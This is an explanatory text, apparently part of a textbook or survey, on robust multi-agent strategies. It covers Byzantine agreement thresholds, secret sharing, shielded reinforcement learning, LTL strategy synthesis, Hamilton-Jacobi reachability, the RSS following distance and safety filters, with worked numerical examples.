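Robust plans often don't exist. Halpern notes that they are guaranteed to exist in general only when k = 1 and t = 0, which is Nash equilibrium. *Does Nash Envy Immunity* (2017) reports a more encouraging result by Gradwohl and Reingold: in games with certain properties, an honest player's equilibrium payoff barely changes as long as the number of Byzantine players stays below a threshold.

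*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Brenguier, 2013) relaxes immunity by allowing each agent that follows the plan to lose up to r. Its example is a file server that keeps a table of two connected clients. The paper compares four versions of the server's program. In three of them, a client can gain by reconnecting at the right moment, so no plan for the clients is even 1-resilient.

Brenguier finds robust plans by turning the group's problem into a game between two imaginary players, Eve and Adam. In each round, Eve proposes an action for every agent, and Adam decides what the agents actually do. The game keeps a list of the agents whose actions Adam has changed. Adam wins if the list is short enough and either an agent on it has gained or an agent off it has lost more than r. A strategy that wins for Eve whatever Adam does is a robust plan. Because one player wins exactly when the other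 loses, the methods for two-player zero-sum games apply again. For long-run average payoffs and plans without randomness, a program can determine whether a robust plan exists using a reasonable amount of memory, but it may take a very long time. If the plan may use both randomness and memory of past play, no program can answer the question in every case, even with three players.

An agent can guarantee its security level alone by playing its maximin strategy, but it benefits from a t-immune plan only if all but t of the other agents follow the plan too. If they do, it can expect its normal payoff, which may be far above its security level. This advantage disappears if t equals the number of other agents, because the plan then gives each agent no more than it could have secured by itself.

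### The one-third threshold

Sometimes the group only needs to agree. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the best-known version of this problem in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem. A general sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Up to t members of the group, perhaps including the general, are traitors who may say anything to anyone. The loyal lieutenants must all reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, they must follow the order.

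With two lieutenants and one possible traitor, no procedure can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal general. Suppose the general tells Ana to attack, and Ben tells Ana that his own order was to retreat. If Ben is lying, the general is loyal and Ana must attack. But the general may instead be the traitor and have given them different orders. Ana receives the same messages in both cases, so she must attack in both. Ben, who heard "retreat" from the general and "attack" from Ana, must retreat for the same reason. When the general is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Longer conversations don't help, because a traitor can keep answering as a loyal agent with a different order would.

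The argument extends to any group in which a third or more may be traitors. Suppose a procedure worked for n agents with up to t traitors, where n ≤ 3t. Three people could divide the n roles among themselves, playing at most t each. A single traitor among them would control at most t roles, which the procedure tolerates. The procedure would then solve the problem for three people with one traitor, which is impossible, so n must be at least 3t + 1.

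With four agents, the loyal ones can agree on an order even if one agent is a traitor. Suppose a general sends an order to three lieutenants, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was, then follows the majority of the three versions they now hold. If the general is loyal, at most one lieutenant lies, so every loyal lieutenant has at least two correct versions and follows the real order. If the general is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same majority. With more traitors, the lieutenants need more rounds, in which they report what the others told them.

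The procedure guarantees only that the loyal lieutenants act together, so a treacherous general can still get them all to attack at the wrong time.

### Signatures and other aids

The impossibility proof works only if Ben can lie about his order. If the general signs each order and nobody can forge a signature, Ben can pass on "retreat" only if the general signed it. Ana and Ben then show each other their orders. If the general signed both "attack" and "retreat", they know the general is the traitor and can both fall back on a default, such as retreating.

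When one agent gives the order, signatures make the generals problem solvable for any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive on time and everyone knows everyone else's signature. When every agent starts with its own opinion, and the group must adopt any opinion that all the loyal agents share, loyal agents must be in the majority. Otherwise the traitors could claim the opposite opinion with valid signatures and look just like a loyal group.

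Selfish agents raise the total number of agents needed. If everybody could trust a mediator, the general would give the mediator the order to pass on. Halpern summarises when agents can get the same result without a mediator by talking among themselves, even if up to k selfish agents act together and up to t others behave arbitrarily.

| What the agents have | Agents needed | For k = 1 and t = 1 |
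|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
| A channel that everyone hears alike (approximate) | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography (approximate) | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and established public keys (approximate) | n > k + t | 3 |

"Approximate" means that an agent can gain at most a small margin, chosen in advance, by deviating. With no selfish agents, the threshold in the top row is the same as in the generals problem.

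The threshold of 3k + 3t comes from secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret into n pieces, one for each agent, so that any m pieces reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. The k selfish agents and the t arbitrary ones may pool their pieces, so m must be more than k + t. They may also all hand over false pieces, and honest agents can correct that many errors only if m is at most n − 2(k + t). Both conditions can hold only if n is more than 3k + 3t.

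Abraham and colleagues also had to deal with agents who want to learn the secret and keep it from others. Such an agent might collect everyone else's pieces and withhold its own. In their procedure, the pieces exchanged in each round reveal the secret with probability α and are otherwise dummies, and nobody can tell which until all the pieces are in. Suppose an agent gets 3 if everyone learns the secret, 5 if it alone does, and 0 if it doesn't learn it. Withholding a piece then brings 5α on average, because the others stop as soon as a piece is missing. If α is at most 0.6, withholding is no better than cooperating, which brings 3.

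If agents need all n pieces to recover the secret, the procedure is resilient to coalitions of up to n − 1 agents. But it isn't even 1-immune, because one broken machine that never sends its piece stops everyone from learning the secret.

### Agreeing on a number

Agents that share a measurement, such as a temperature, usually need to agree only approximately. If each adopts the average of all reports, a single liar can move the result as far as it likes. To prevent this, each agent can discard the t highest and t lowest reports and average the rest.

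The remaining values always lie within the range of the honest reports. At most t false reports can be higher than every honest one, so they are all among the t highest reports, which the agent discards. The same is true of false reports that are lower than every honest one.

Take three honest sensors that read 20.0, 20.4 and 21.0 degrees, and a fourth that tells each of them something different.

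| The fourth sensor's report | Values left after discarding | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20.4 and 21.0 | 20.7 |
| −50 | 20.0 and 20.4 | 20.2 |
| 20.5 | 20.4 and 20.5 | 20.45 |

The honest estimates were 1 degree apart and are now 0.5 degrees apart. With four agents and one liar, the gap shrinks by at least half in every round, whatever the liar reports, so ten rounds bring it below a thousandth of a degree. The liar still has some influence over where the group ends up between 20 and 21 degrees.

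With only three agents and one liar, discarding the highest and lowest reports leaves just the middle one. The liar can send each honest agent a report that makes that agent's own current value the middle one, so neither honest agent ever changes its value. As before, tolerating t liars requires at least 3t + 1 agents. When agents hear only from their neighbours, having enough agents in the whole group isn't sufficient, because a few liars may make up most of one agent's neighbourhood.

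### Agreement among enough agents

Many tasks don't need every agent to take part. If two wolves can bring down a deer but a wolf that attacks alone gets hurt, the pack needs at least two to attack or none. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *IBGP*, call this the Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem. There are n honest agents and t hostile ones, and some of the honest agents are ready to act. Either at least k honest agents must act or none, and if all n are ready, at least k must act.

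A single count of messages can't achieve this. Let n = 5, t = 1 and k = 3, and let each ready agent act if it counts at least four declarations of readiness, including its own. If three honest agents are ready, the attacker can declare itself ready to only one of them. That agent counts four declarations and acts, while the other two count three and don't act. Requiring five declarations creates the same problem when four honest agents are ready.

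Mao and colleagues instead have the agents repeat the count over a random number of rounds. A trusted random source decides when to stop and reveals this only in the last round. In each earlier round, an agent stays ready only if it counts at least k + t declarations (four in the example). In the last round, it acts if it counts at least k.

If fewer than k honest agents are ready at the start, the attackers can't bring the count to k + t even if they all help, and everyone drops out. If at least k + t are ready, they all act whatever the attackers do. If the number is in between, the attacker can split the group, for example by making one of three ready agents drop out. But the remaining two then count at most three declarations, which is too few, so they drop out in the next ordinary round. The split does harm only if the last round comes immediately after it, and the attacker has to guess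 when that will be. If the number of rounds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, the chance of failure is at most 5%, and lowering it further takes more rounds.

The random stopping time serves the same purpose as the dummy rounds in secret sharing. The only power it leaves attackers is to stop the group from acting when at least k but fewer than k + t honest agents are ready.

Mao and colleagues claim that the method can tolerate up to 50% malicious agents, against 33% for full agreement. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage. The group needs at least k + t honest agents to be sure of acting, so attackers can make up at most t/(k + 2t) of the total. That is 25% with k = 2 and t = 1, and it approaches 50% only when attackers greatly outnumber the agents needed for the task. The method also relies on a trusted random source and allows a small chance of failure.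 It assumes that every agent knows k and t, and that attackers can corrupt messages but not actions. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it works only for tasks with a specific target to agree on.

Mao and colleagues tested it in eight simulated settings: four hunts, two games in which several agents must arrive somewhere together, and two battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents first learned to play without attackers. The researchers then trained the attackers' messages to do as much damage as possible and measured what share of the agents' original performance remained.

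| Method | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|
| Imperfect BGP | 96–100% in seven settings, 51.5% in the eighth |
| Training agents and attackers in turn | 0–20% |
| Majority vote over random subsets of messages (AME) | 6–100% |
| Filtering out suspicious messages (ADMAC) | 6–65% |

The rival methods' ranges leave out settings in which they failed to learn the task. In the setting with 51.5%, two of three soldiers must attack an enemy that shoots from a distance. One of the arrival games had the same numbers of honest agents, attackers and required participants, yet the method kept 96.7% there. It probably did worse with the soldiers because waiting for agreement is dangerous under fire. The measure compares each method only with its own performance without attackers, so a method that did badly even then could still score 100%.

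### When the limit on faulty agents is wrong

Each of these methods needs a value for t, and the guarantees can fail completely if there are more than t hostile agents. Suppose a fifth sensor joins the four above and also lies, but the agents still discard only the highest and lowest reports. If both liars report 90, the honest agents will average 20.4, 21.0 and 90 and get 43.8 degrees. In the example with n = 5 and k = 3, a second attacker removes the protection of the random stopping time. Two ready agents and two attackers make four declarations in every round, so the attackers don't have to guess anything. The two agents always stay ready until the end and then act without the third agent they need.

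A designer can choose a larger t to be safe, but tolerating each additional traitor in the generals problem requires three more agents. In Imperfect BGP, a larger t also lets attackers stop the group from acting in more situations.

Designers often justify a value for t by arguing that more than t agents are unlikely to fail together. Suppose there are ten agents, which is enough for t = 3, and each fails with probability 5%. If the failures are independent, the probability that four or more fail is about one in a thousand. If the agents are copies of the same program and fail because of the same bug, the probability that all ten fail together is 5%, almost fifty times as high. Even if only a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, the probability that four or more fail is about 0.6%, more than five times the figure for independent failures. Adding copies reduces the risk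 from independent failures but not from shared ones.

An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose. Abraham and colleagues mention a player who takes over several machines in a network. Brenguier mentions a person who owns both a laptop and a phone, which the other participants would count as two agents. The relevant number is therefore how many agents a single bug, owner or successful attack could affect.

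One remedy is to use several different programs and count each as a single agent. If ten agents run four programs, in groups of three, three, two and two, a bug in any one program affects at most three agents, which is within the limit of t = 3. With only three programs, at least one must run on four or more agents, which is too many. Tolerating one bad program therefore takes at least four programs, just as tolerating one traitor takes four agents. Programs from different teams may still fail together if they share a library, a supplier or a misreading of the same specification.

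## How can an agent guarantee that a rule is never broken?

Most of the guarantees so far limit an average loss or keep a group in agreement, but some requirements are stricter. If a robot must never hit a person, one collision is a failure, however well it does the rest of the time. Computer scientists handle such requirements with strategy synthesis, in which a designer writes down the requirement and a program either finds a strategy that satisfies it whatever the co-agents do or proves that none exists.

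### A game on a graph

The program treats the problem as a game in which two players move a token around a graph. Each point on the graph is a state that belongs to either the agent or the co-agent, and its owner chooses where the token goes next. The agent wins if the whole sequence of states the token visits satisfies the requirement. Several co-agents count as one opponent, as in the calculation of the security level.

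In the following example, the token starts at A and the agent must keep it out of U.

| State | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agent | Wait at A, go to C, go to D |
| B | Agent | Go to D |
| C | Co-agent | Go to A, go to B |
| D | Co-agent | Go to B, go to U |
| U | Nobody | None (forbidden state) |

When the players move at the same time, the program can treat the co-agent as moving second, with knowledge of the agent's move. Murano, Neider and Zimmermann use this conversion for groups of agents in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. The conversion would underestimate the average payoff an agent can guarantee, but it is right for a rule that must hold in every play, because a co-agent that guesses the agent's move can do as much damage as one that knows it. Randomising therefore doesn't help guarantee such a rule. In the two-site game, protecting site 1 three quarters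 of the time limits the average loss but can't guarantee that every attack fails.

### Working backwards from the forbidden state

The algorithm for "never reach a forbidden state" finds every state from which the co-agent can force a violation:

1. Mark the forbidden state as lost.
2. Mark a co-agent's state as lost if at least one of its moves leads to a lost state.
3. Mark an agent's state as lost if all of its moves lead to lost states.
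4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining states are the safe set.

In the example, D is lost because the co-agent can move from there to U. B is lost because its only move leads to D, and C is lost because the co-agent can move from there to B. A is not lost, because the agent can wait there. The safe set is therefore A alone, and the agent's only safe strategy is to wait there forever.

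The agent can guarantee that the rule is never broken exactly when play starts in a safe state. When the agent moves from a safe state, at least one move leads to another safe state, and when the co-agent moves from one, every move does. An agent that always picks a safe move therefore never leaves the safe set. From a lost state, the co-agent can always bring the token closer to U. From C, the token reaches U in three moves, through B and D.

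The running time grows in proportion to the number of moves in the graph, so a graph with millions of states is manageable. But a system with 30 on/off switches already has about a billion states.

Waiting at A is safe but useless if the agent has work to do at C. Suppose the designer assumes that the co-agent never moves from C to B. Then the only move from C leads back to A, the algorithm stops after marking D and B, and the safe set is A and C. The agent can now work at C as often as it likes, although it must still avoid D. If the assumption is wrong, a single visit to C can end in U.

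An agent in a lost state has no guarantee of avoiding harm, but it may still avoid it. For example, a friendly co-agent at D could send the token back to B every time. The algorithm does not account for how likely this is, so it can rule out actions that would almost always turn out well.

### Rules about time

Many rules concern the order or timing of events. Designers often write them in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". With one step per second, three requirements might be:

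- The water level never falls below 1 litre: G(level ≥ 1)
- Whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds: G(opens → (open and X open and XX open))
- Every request eventually gets a reply: G(request → F reply)

The first two are safety requirements from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). A play that breaks one of them does so at a definite moment. The third has no such moment, because a late reply could still come.

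A program can turn any safety requirement into a forbidden state by adding a monitor to the graph. The valve's monitor has four ordinary states: closed, in the first second open, in the second second open, and open for longer. Closing the valve during the first two seconds leads to a fifth, forbidden state. The program pairs each state of the original graph with each state of the monitor, then works backwards as before. A requirement like the third needs repeated backward searches, because the agent must always be able to bring about another reply.

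The monitors can become enormous. For a requirement of length n, a monitor that may guess how the play will continue can need about 2ⁿ states. Removing the guesswork can raise this to about 2^(2ⁿ), which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ for n = 10. Synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no method can avoid this kind of growth for every requirement. Many useful rules are much easier, such as the valve rule, whose monitor has five states.

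### Shields

An agent can get part of its strategy from synthesis and learn the rest. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward, and it may break rules along the way. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed adding a shield, a separate component that restricts the learner to moves that keep it in the safe set. One kind of shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice. Another lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In the example, the shield at A would allow only waiting. If the co-agent never moves from C to B, the shield would also allow going to C.

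The guarantee holds during and after training, regardless of how the learner works internally. The shield intervenes before a violation occurs, because waiting for one would be too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With a shield that assumed the worst about the adversary's moves, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. In another, which contained lava, an agent without a shield learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so good performance on the task did not show that it had learned to be safe.

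A shield is only as reliable as the graph it is built from. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a coarse model of the environment, provided that it includes everything the real environment might do. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume the environment's dynamics are known, though designers seldom know them.

Shields can also be too cautious when several agents work together. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the team does best if the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's choice must be safe whatever its teammate does, each agent is allowed to choose only 0. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first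 can safely choose 1.

Here the second agent's own shield enforces the promise, so the first agent doesn't have to trust the second. In larger problems, agents may rely on each other's promises, which could make the reasoning circular. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole set of promises at once and letting the learning program choose only among sets that pass. The guarantee doesn't hold if a teammate removes its shield.

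### Relying on what others want

An agent may know what other agents are trying to achieve even if it can't see or control their strategies. In *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues let a designer assume that each of the other agents follows some strategy that enforces a stated goal. The agent then needs a strategy that works against all strategies of that kind, rather than against every possible strategy.

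Suppose the co-agent in the five-state example wants to keep the token out of B. It can enforce this by always moving the token from C to A and from D to U. An agent that knows this goal can safely visit C. The agent must still avoid D, where the co-agent would move the token to U as a hostile one would, though only to keep it out of B.

An agent's assumptions about a peer can include what that peer assumes about others. Aminof and colleagues prove that such nesting doesn't raise the complexity class of synthesis when the number of agents is fixed. They can also check whether a group of agents will satisfy a requirement whichever permitted strategies its members choose.

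Assuming that a co-agent enforces a goal is stronger than assuming that it has one. A co-agent might want to keep the token out of B but move it there by mistake, and the agent's own requirement may then fail.

Aminof and colleagues also construct a "guardrail", a monitor that detects when an agent's moves no longer fit any strategy it is supposed to use. It needs only the history of play, so it works even if nobody understands how the agent makes decisions. In the example, it would flag the co-agent as soon as the token moved from C to B, but that would be too late to protect the agent, which would already be in a lost state. The guardrail also can't detect that a co-agent has broken a promise to do something "eventually", because the co-agent might still do it later.

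Knowing that a partner wants to cooperate is not always enough either. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider two robots that choose at the same time between two charging bays, each with room for one robot. They call a strategy robust to a set of partner strategies if it leads to an acceptable joint action whichever of those strategies the partner follows. If the partner may choose either bay, neither choice is robust, even though both robots want to use different bays.

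Qi and colleagues therefore let the robots respond to each other before they commit. Each robot's intention is a number, positive for one bay and negative for the other, and each number moves away from the other robot's. A small difference grows until the numbers have opposite signs, and the robots go to different bays. If the numbers were exactly equal, they would stay equal, so two identical robots still need a slight difference between their numbers.

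Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of strategy is robust to every partner committed to one of the acceptable outcomes. The agent must be able to infer its partner's intention in time. They accept that a hostile partner could still go to whichever bay the agent chose, because they consider such behaviour rare in traffic.

### When an assumption fails

Designers often write a requirement in the form "if the assumption holds, then the agent keeps its guarantee". In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever the assumption is false. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann point out in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* that once the environment has broken the assumption, the agent may do anything and still satisfy the requirement. Suppose an automated car must always keep a safe distance if the car ahead always signals before turning. After one missed signal, the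 automated car can satisfy the requirement without keeping a safe distance.

The guarantee is also empty if no co-agent strategy can satisfy the assumption. Suppose the designer assumes that the co-agent in the example forces the token to stay at A forever. The co-agent cannot do this, because the agent chooses the moves at A. Every agent strategy then meets the guarantee, because there are no co-agents it has to work against, and the program may return one that goes straight to D. Designers can prevent this by first checking that at least one co-agent strategy satisfies the assumption.

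Nayak and colleagues use a robust version of LTL to handle assumptions that fail during play. A condition that should always hold can hold to five degrees: at every step, at all but finitely many steps, infinitely often, at least once, or never. The agent must keep its guarantee to at least the same degree as the assumption holds. If the car ahead misses only a few signals, the automated car is allowed to fail to keep its distance only finitely many times. Murano and colleagues extend this to groups of agents, so that small violations by outsiders cause only small violations of the group's goals. In both cases, the robust logic has the same complexity class as the ordinary version.

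This prevents an agent from abandoning its duties after someone else's minor mistake. But "finitely many" could mean a million, and the degrees don't distinguish a near miss from a fatal crash. They also don't protect an agent from irreversible harm. In the five-state example, the co-agent can put the token in U permanently by breaking its promise just once, moving from C to B. This small violation of the assumption would cause a large violation of the guarantee, so the agent must again wait at A to meet the robust requirement.

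### Taking advantage of harmless moves

A worst-case strategy can also waste opportunities when the other agent is not hostile. Nayak and colleagues give an example in which the opponent chooses between two branches of a graph. On the first, the agent can make a desired condition hold infinitely often but not permanently, while on the second it can reach a state where the condition holds forever. An ordinary synthesis program assumes the opponent will choose the first branch, so it places no requirements on what the agent does on the second. Its strategy may therefore return the game to the start, which gives the opponent another chance to choose the first branch.

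An adaptive strategy instead aims for the best result that the agent can still guarantee after any sequence of moves. If the opponent takes the branch that is better for the agent, the agent goes to the state where the condition holds forever. Unlike in the poker methods that exploit a model of the opponent, the agent does not predict the opponent's moves. It recalculates what it can guarantee after the opponent's move has improved its position.

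Nayak and colleagues also define strongly adaptive strategies, which give the opponent as many opportunities as possible to make such moves. These strategies don't always exist. Their algorithms for both kinds take doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does in the worst case.

### Counting disturbances

An agent can choose a safe action and still fail to carry it out. A motor may jam, or a gust of wind may push a drone sideways. In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) measure how many of these disturbances it takes to make a strategy fail, and call this number the strategy's breaking point. They argue that treating every disturbance as the move of an unlimited adversary is too pessimistic and can rule out efficient routes.

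Suppose each gust pushes a drone one square towards some trees. If the drone flies right beside the trees, one gust will push it into them, but if its route leaves two empty squares in between, it takes three gusts, even if they all come at once.

To calculate the breaking point, the program makes a copy of the graph for each number of disturbances the opponent has left. Each disturbance moves the token to the copy with one fewer left. The program can then solve this larger game with standard methods. In the five-state example, suppose a disturbance can push the token from A to C while the agent is trying to wait. A hostile co-agent can then force the token into U, so one push is enough to break the strategy. If the co-agent never moves from C to B, no number of pushes will break it.

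When outcomes are partly random, the number of disturbances needed to make a strategy fail can differ between the worst case and the average. In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, the agent must reach its goal with a probability above 0.4. An opponent must be able to use two disturbances to prevent this, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But the opponent needs only 1.1 disturbances on average if it always disturbs the agent in the first state and does so with probability 0.2 in the second. If a strategy fails only under an endless series of disturbances, Grover and colleagues measure how frequent they must be.

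The program calculates the breaking point, whereas a designer has to set the limit t on Byzantine agents in advance. The designer can then judge whether that many disturbances are likely, keeping in mind that disturbances, like faulty agents, may share a cause.

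## How are guarantees computed for vehicles and robots?

The safe-set algorithm for graphs goes through the states one by one, which is impossible for a car because its position and speed vary continuously. Rufus Isaacs developed a theory for such cases in the early 1950s at RAND, a research organisation in California. RAND's *Differential Games I* introduces the basic ideas through military problems of pursuit, battle and aiming. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) gives the formal definition of a differential game. Isaacs later revised these reports for the first four chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965).

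### Differential games

In a differential game, the state x changes at a rate f(x, a, b), where a is the agent's control and b is the co-agent's. Both can change their controls at any instant, within fixed limits. A margin l(x) measures how far the state is from breaking a rule and is negative when the rule is broken. The agent tries to keep the margin nonnegative, while the co-agent tries to make it negative.

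Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the margin is d. The agent can brake at up to 4 m/s², but someone behind the cart can push it, which cancels up to 1 m/s² of the braking. At 6 m/s, the cart may therefore need 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. If it is 5 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but the agent can no longer be sure of stopping in time. This is the equivalent of a lost state on a graph. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the risk of steering into such states without yet breaking a rule.

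The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can from then on. For the cart, this is d − v²/6. At 6 m/s, the value is 4 when the cart is 10 metres from the wall and −1 when it is 5 metres away. The safe set contains every state whose value is at least 0.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition

For most vehicles, nobody can write the value as a short formula, so a program has to compute it. Let V(x, T) be the smallest margin over the next T seconds only. With no time left, V(x, 0) is the current margin l(x). Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the safe set for any T follows from solving

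∂V/∂T = min { 0, max over a of ( min over b of ∇V · f(x, a, b) ) }

This is a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition. Its parts have the following meanings:

- ∂V/∂T is how fast the value changes as the time horizon gets longer.
- ∇V lists how much the value changes with each component of the state, such as distance or speed. Multiplying it by f gives the rate at which the value changes as the state moves.
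- The inner minimum is the co-agent's choice of the control that lowers the value fastest. The outer maximum is the agent's choice of the control that leaves it best off after that.
- The minimum with 0 keeps the value from rising as the horizon gets longer, because a later recovery can't undo an earlier violation. Without it, an agent could drive through the forbidden region and come out on the other side before time ran out.

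The value often stops changing as T grows, so that ∂V/∂T = 0. This happens for the cart, whose value changes by 1 for each metre of distance and by −v/3 for each unit of speed. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate b − a, so the value changes at rate −v + v(a − b)/3. With full braking (a = 4) and a full push (b = 1), this rate is 0. If the agent brakes any less against a full push, the value falls. Solving the condition therefore gives the agent both a safe set and a strategy.

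When time advances in steps, the calculation is more like the one for graphs. The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the best value the agent can guarantee at the next step. The program again works backwards from the end, but it gives each state a number instead of marking it safe or lost.

### Which side reacts to the other

For the cart, it makes no difference whether the agent or the co-agent sees the other's control first, because the effects of braking and pushing add up. The order matters when the effect of one control depends on the other. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a corridor and each moves towards one of the two walls. The gap between them grows by 1 m/s if they choose different walls and shrinks by 1 m/s if they choose the same one. The gap therefore always shrinks if the person can react to the robot, and always grows if the robot can react to the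 person.

Mitchell and colleagues give the advantage to the co-agent, who knows the agent's current control but not its future ones. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that this makes the guarantee hold in the worst case. An agent that reacts only to the current state will do at least as well as the calculation predicts. CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, says this makes the set of unsafe states slightly more conservative.

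The calculation can be too pessimistic when the "co-agent" represents a quantity the designer doesn't know, such as the friction of the road. It lets the friction change from moment to moment in whatever way does the most harm, while the real friction may be nearly constant.

### Two aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues applied their method to aircraft that must stay five nautical miles apart. They treated one aircraft as a pursuer trying to get too close and the other as an evader, then swapped the roles. Only the relative position and heading of the two aircraft matter, so three numbers describe the state. An exact solution exists for two identical aircraft, and the computed boundary differed from it by less than 3% of a grid cell on average and by about one cell at most.

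They then ran about 1,600 cases using flight data from the centre that controls high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The pilots weren't trying to collide, so this didn't test the worst case, but it suggests that planning for a hostile pilot needn't cause constant alarms where traffic is thin.

The proof covers the exact solution of the equation, but the program only approximates that solution. Its errors can go in either direction, so the computed safe set may contain a thin layer of unsafe states. A designer who wants a guarantee has to leave a buffer larger than the error.

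### A safe following distance

Some driving problems are simple enough to solve with a formula. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that test drives can't establish safety. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver would take about 30 billion miles, and every software change would restart the testing.

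One of their rules is that a car must not hit the car in front. The agent drives the rear car at speed v_r, and the lead car drives at v_f. The agent takes ρ seconds to react, and may be accelerating at up to *acc* in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least *own*, while the lead car brakes at a rate of at most *lead*. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·acc·ρ² + (v_r + acc·ρ)²/(2·own) − v_f²/(2·lead)

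or 0 if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the agent covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance. The proof is short. Once the two cars have the same speed, the lead car will be the slower one from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

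Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The agent follows the lead car and takes 0.5 s to react, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the agent travels 10 + 0.25 metres before it reacts, reaching 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, and the lead car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

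| Change to the example | Safe distance in metres |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| Lead car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| No limit on the lead car's braking | 65.4 |
| Agent takes 1 s to react | 56.5 |
| Agent brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 |

If the agent keeps a distance of 40.4 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², that distance is 5 metres too short, and the agent may hit the lead car at about 6.3 m/s. The agent can check its own brakes, and braking harder shortens the safe distance. But it has to assume a limit on how hard the lead car can brake, because it can't check that car's brakes.

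Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators should set these limits, because each choice trades safety against usefulness. With no limit on the lead car's braking, the agent would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. But any realistic limit excludes some possible events, such as the lead car hitting a stationary lorry and stopping much faster than its brakes could stop it.

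No car can be guaranteed safe against everything other drivers might do. A car in the middle lane with cars on all sides can't prevent them from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such situations is not to drive. RSS therefore guarantees only that the agent won't cause an accident. If every driver follows the rules and stays within the assumed limits, there will be no accidents.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to prove that the rules for driving along a lane are safe and optimal. Such a proof removes doubts about the algebra, but it can't show that real drivers stay within the limits.

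### Safety filters

An agent that knows its safe set can use any controller and add a safety filter, which plays the same role for continuous motion as a shield does for a graph. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks whether the controller's proposed action is safe, a fallback strategy that can always keep the vehicle in the safe set, and an intervention rule that determines what to do when the proposed action fails the check. As with a shield, the guarantee doesn't depend on the controller, provided that the vehicle starts in the safe set and the fallback works.

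A value-based filter does nothing until the value reaches 0, then switches to the fallback. In the cart example, it would let the controller coast at 6 m/s until the cart was 6 metres from the wall, then brake fully. This gives the controller as much freedom as possible, but if the controller keeps heading for the edge of the safe set, the filter keeps switching on and off, and the vehicle moves jerkily.

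A control barrier function makes the intervention smoother. This is a function h that is negative in every forbidden state and for which the agent can always satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large but more and more slowly as it approaches 0, so it never becomes negative. If a co-agent can interfere, the condition must hold for the worst thing it can do. At each instant, the filter chooses the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition.

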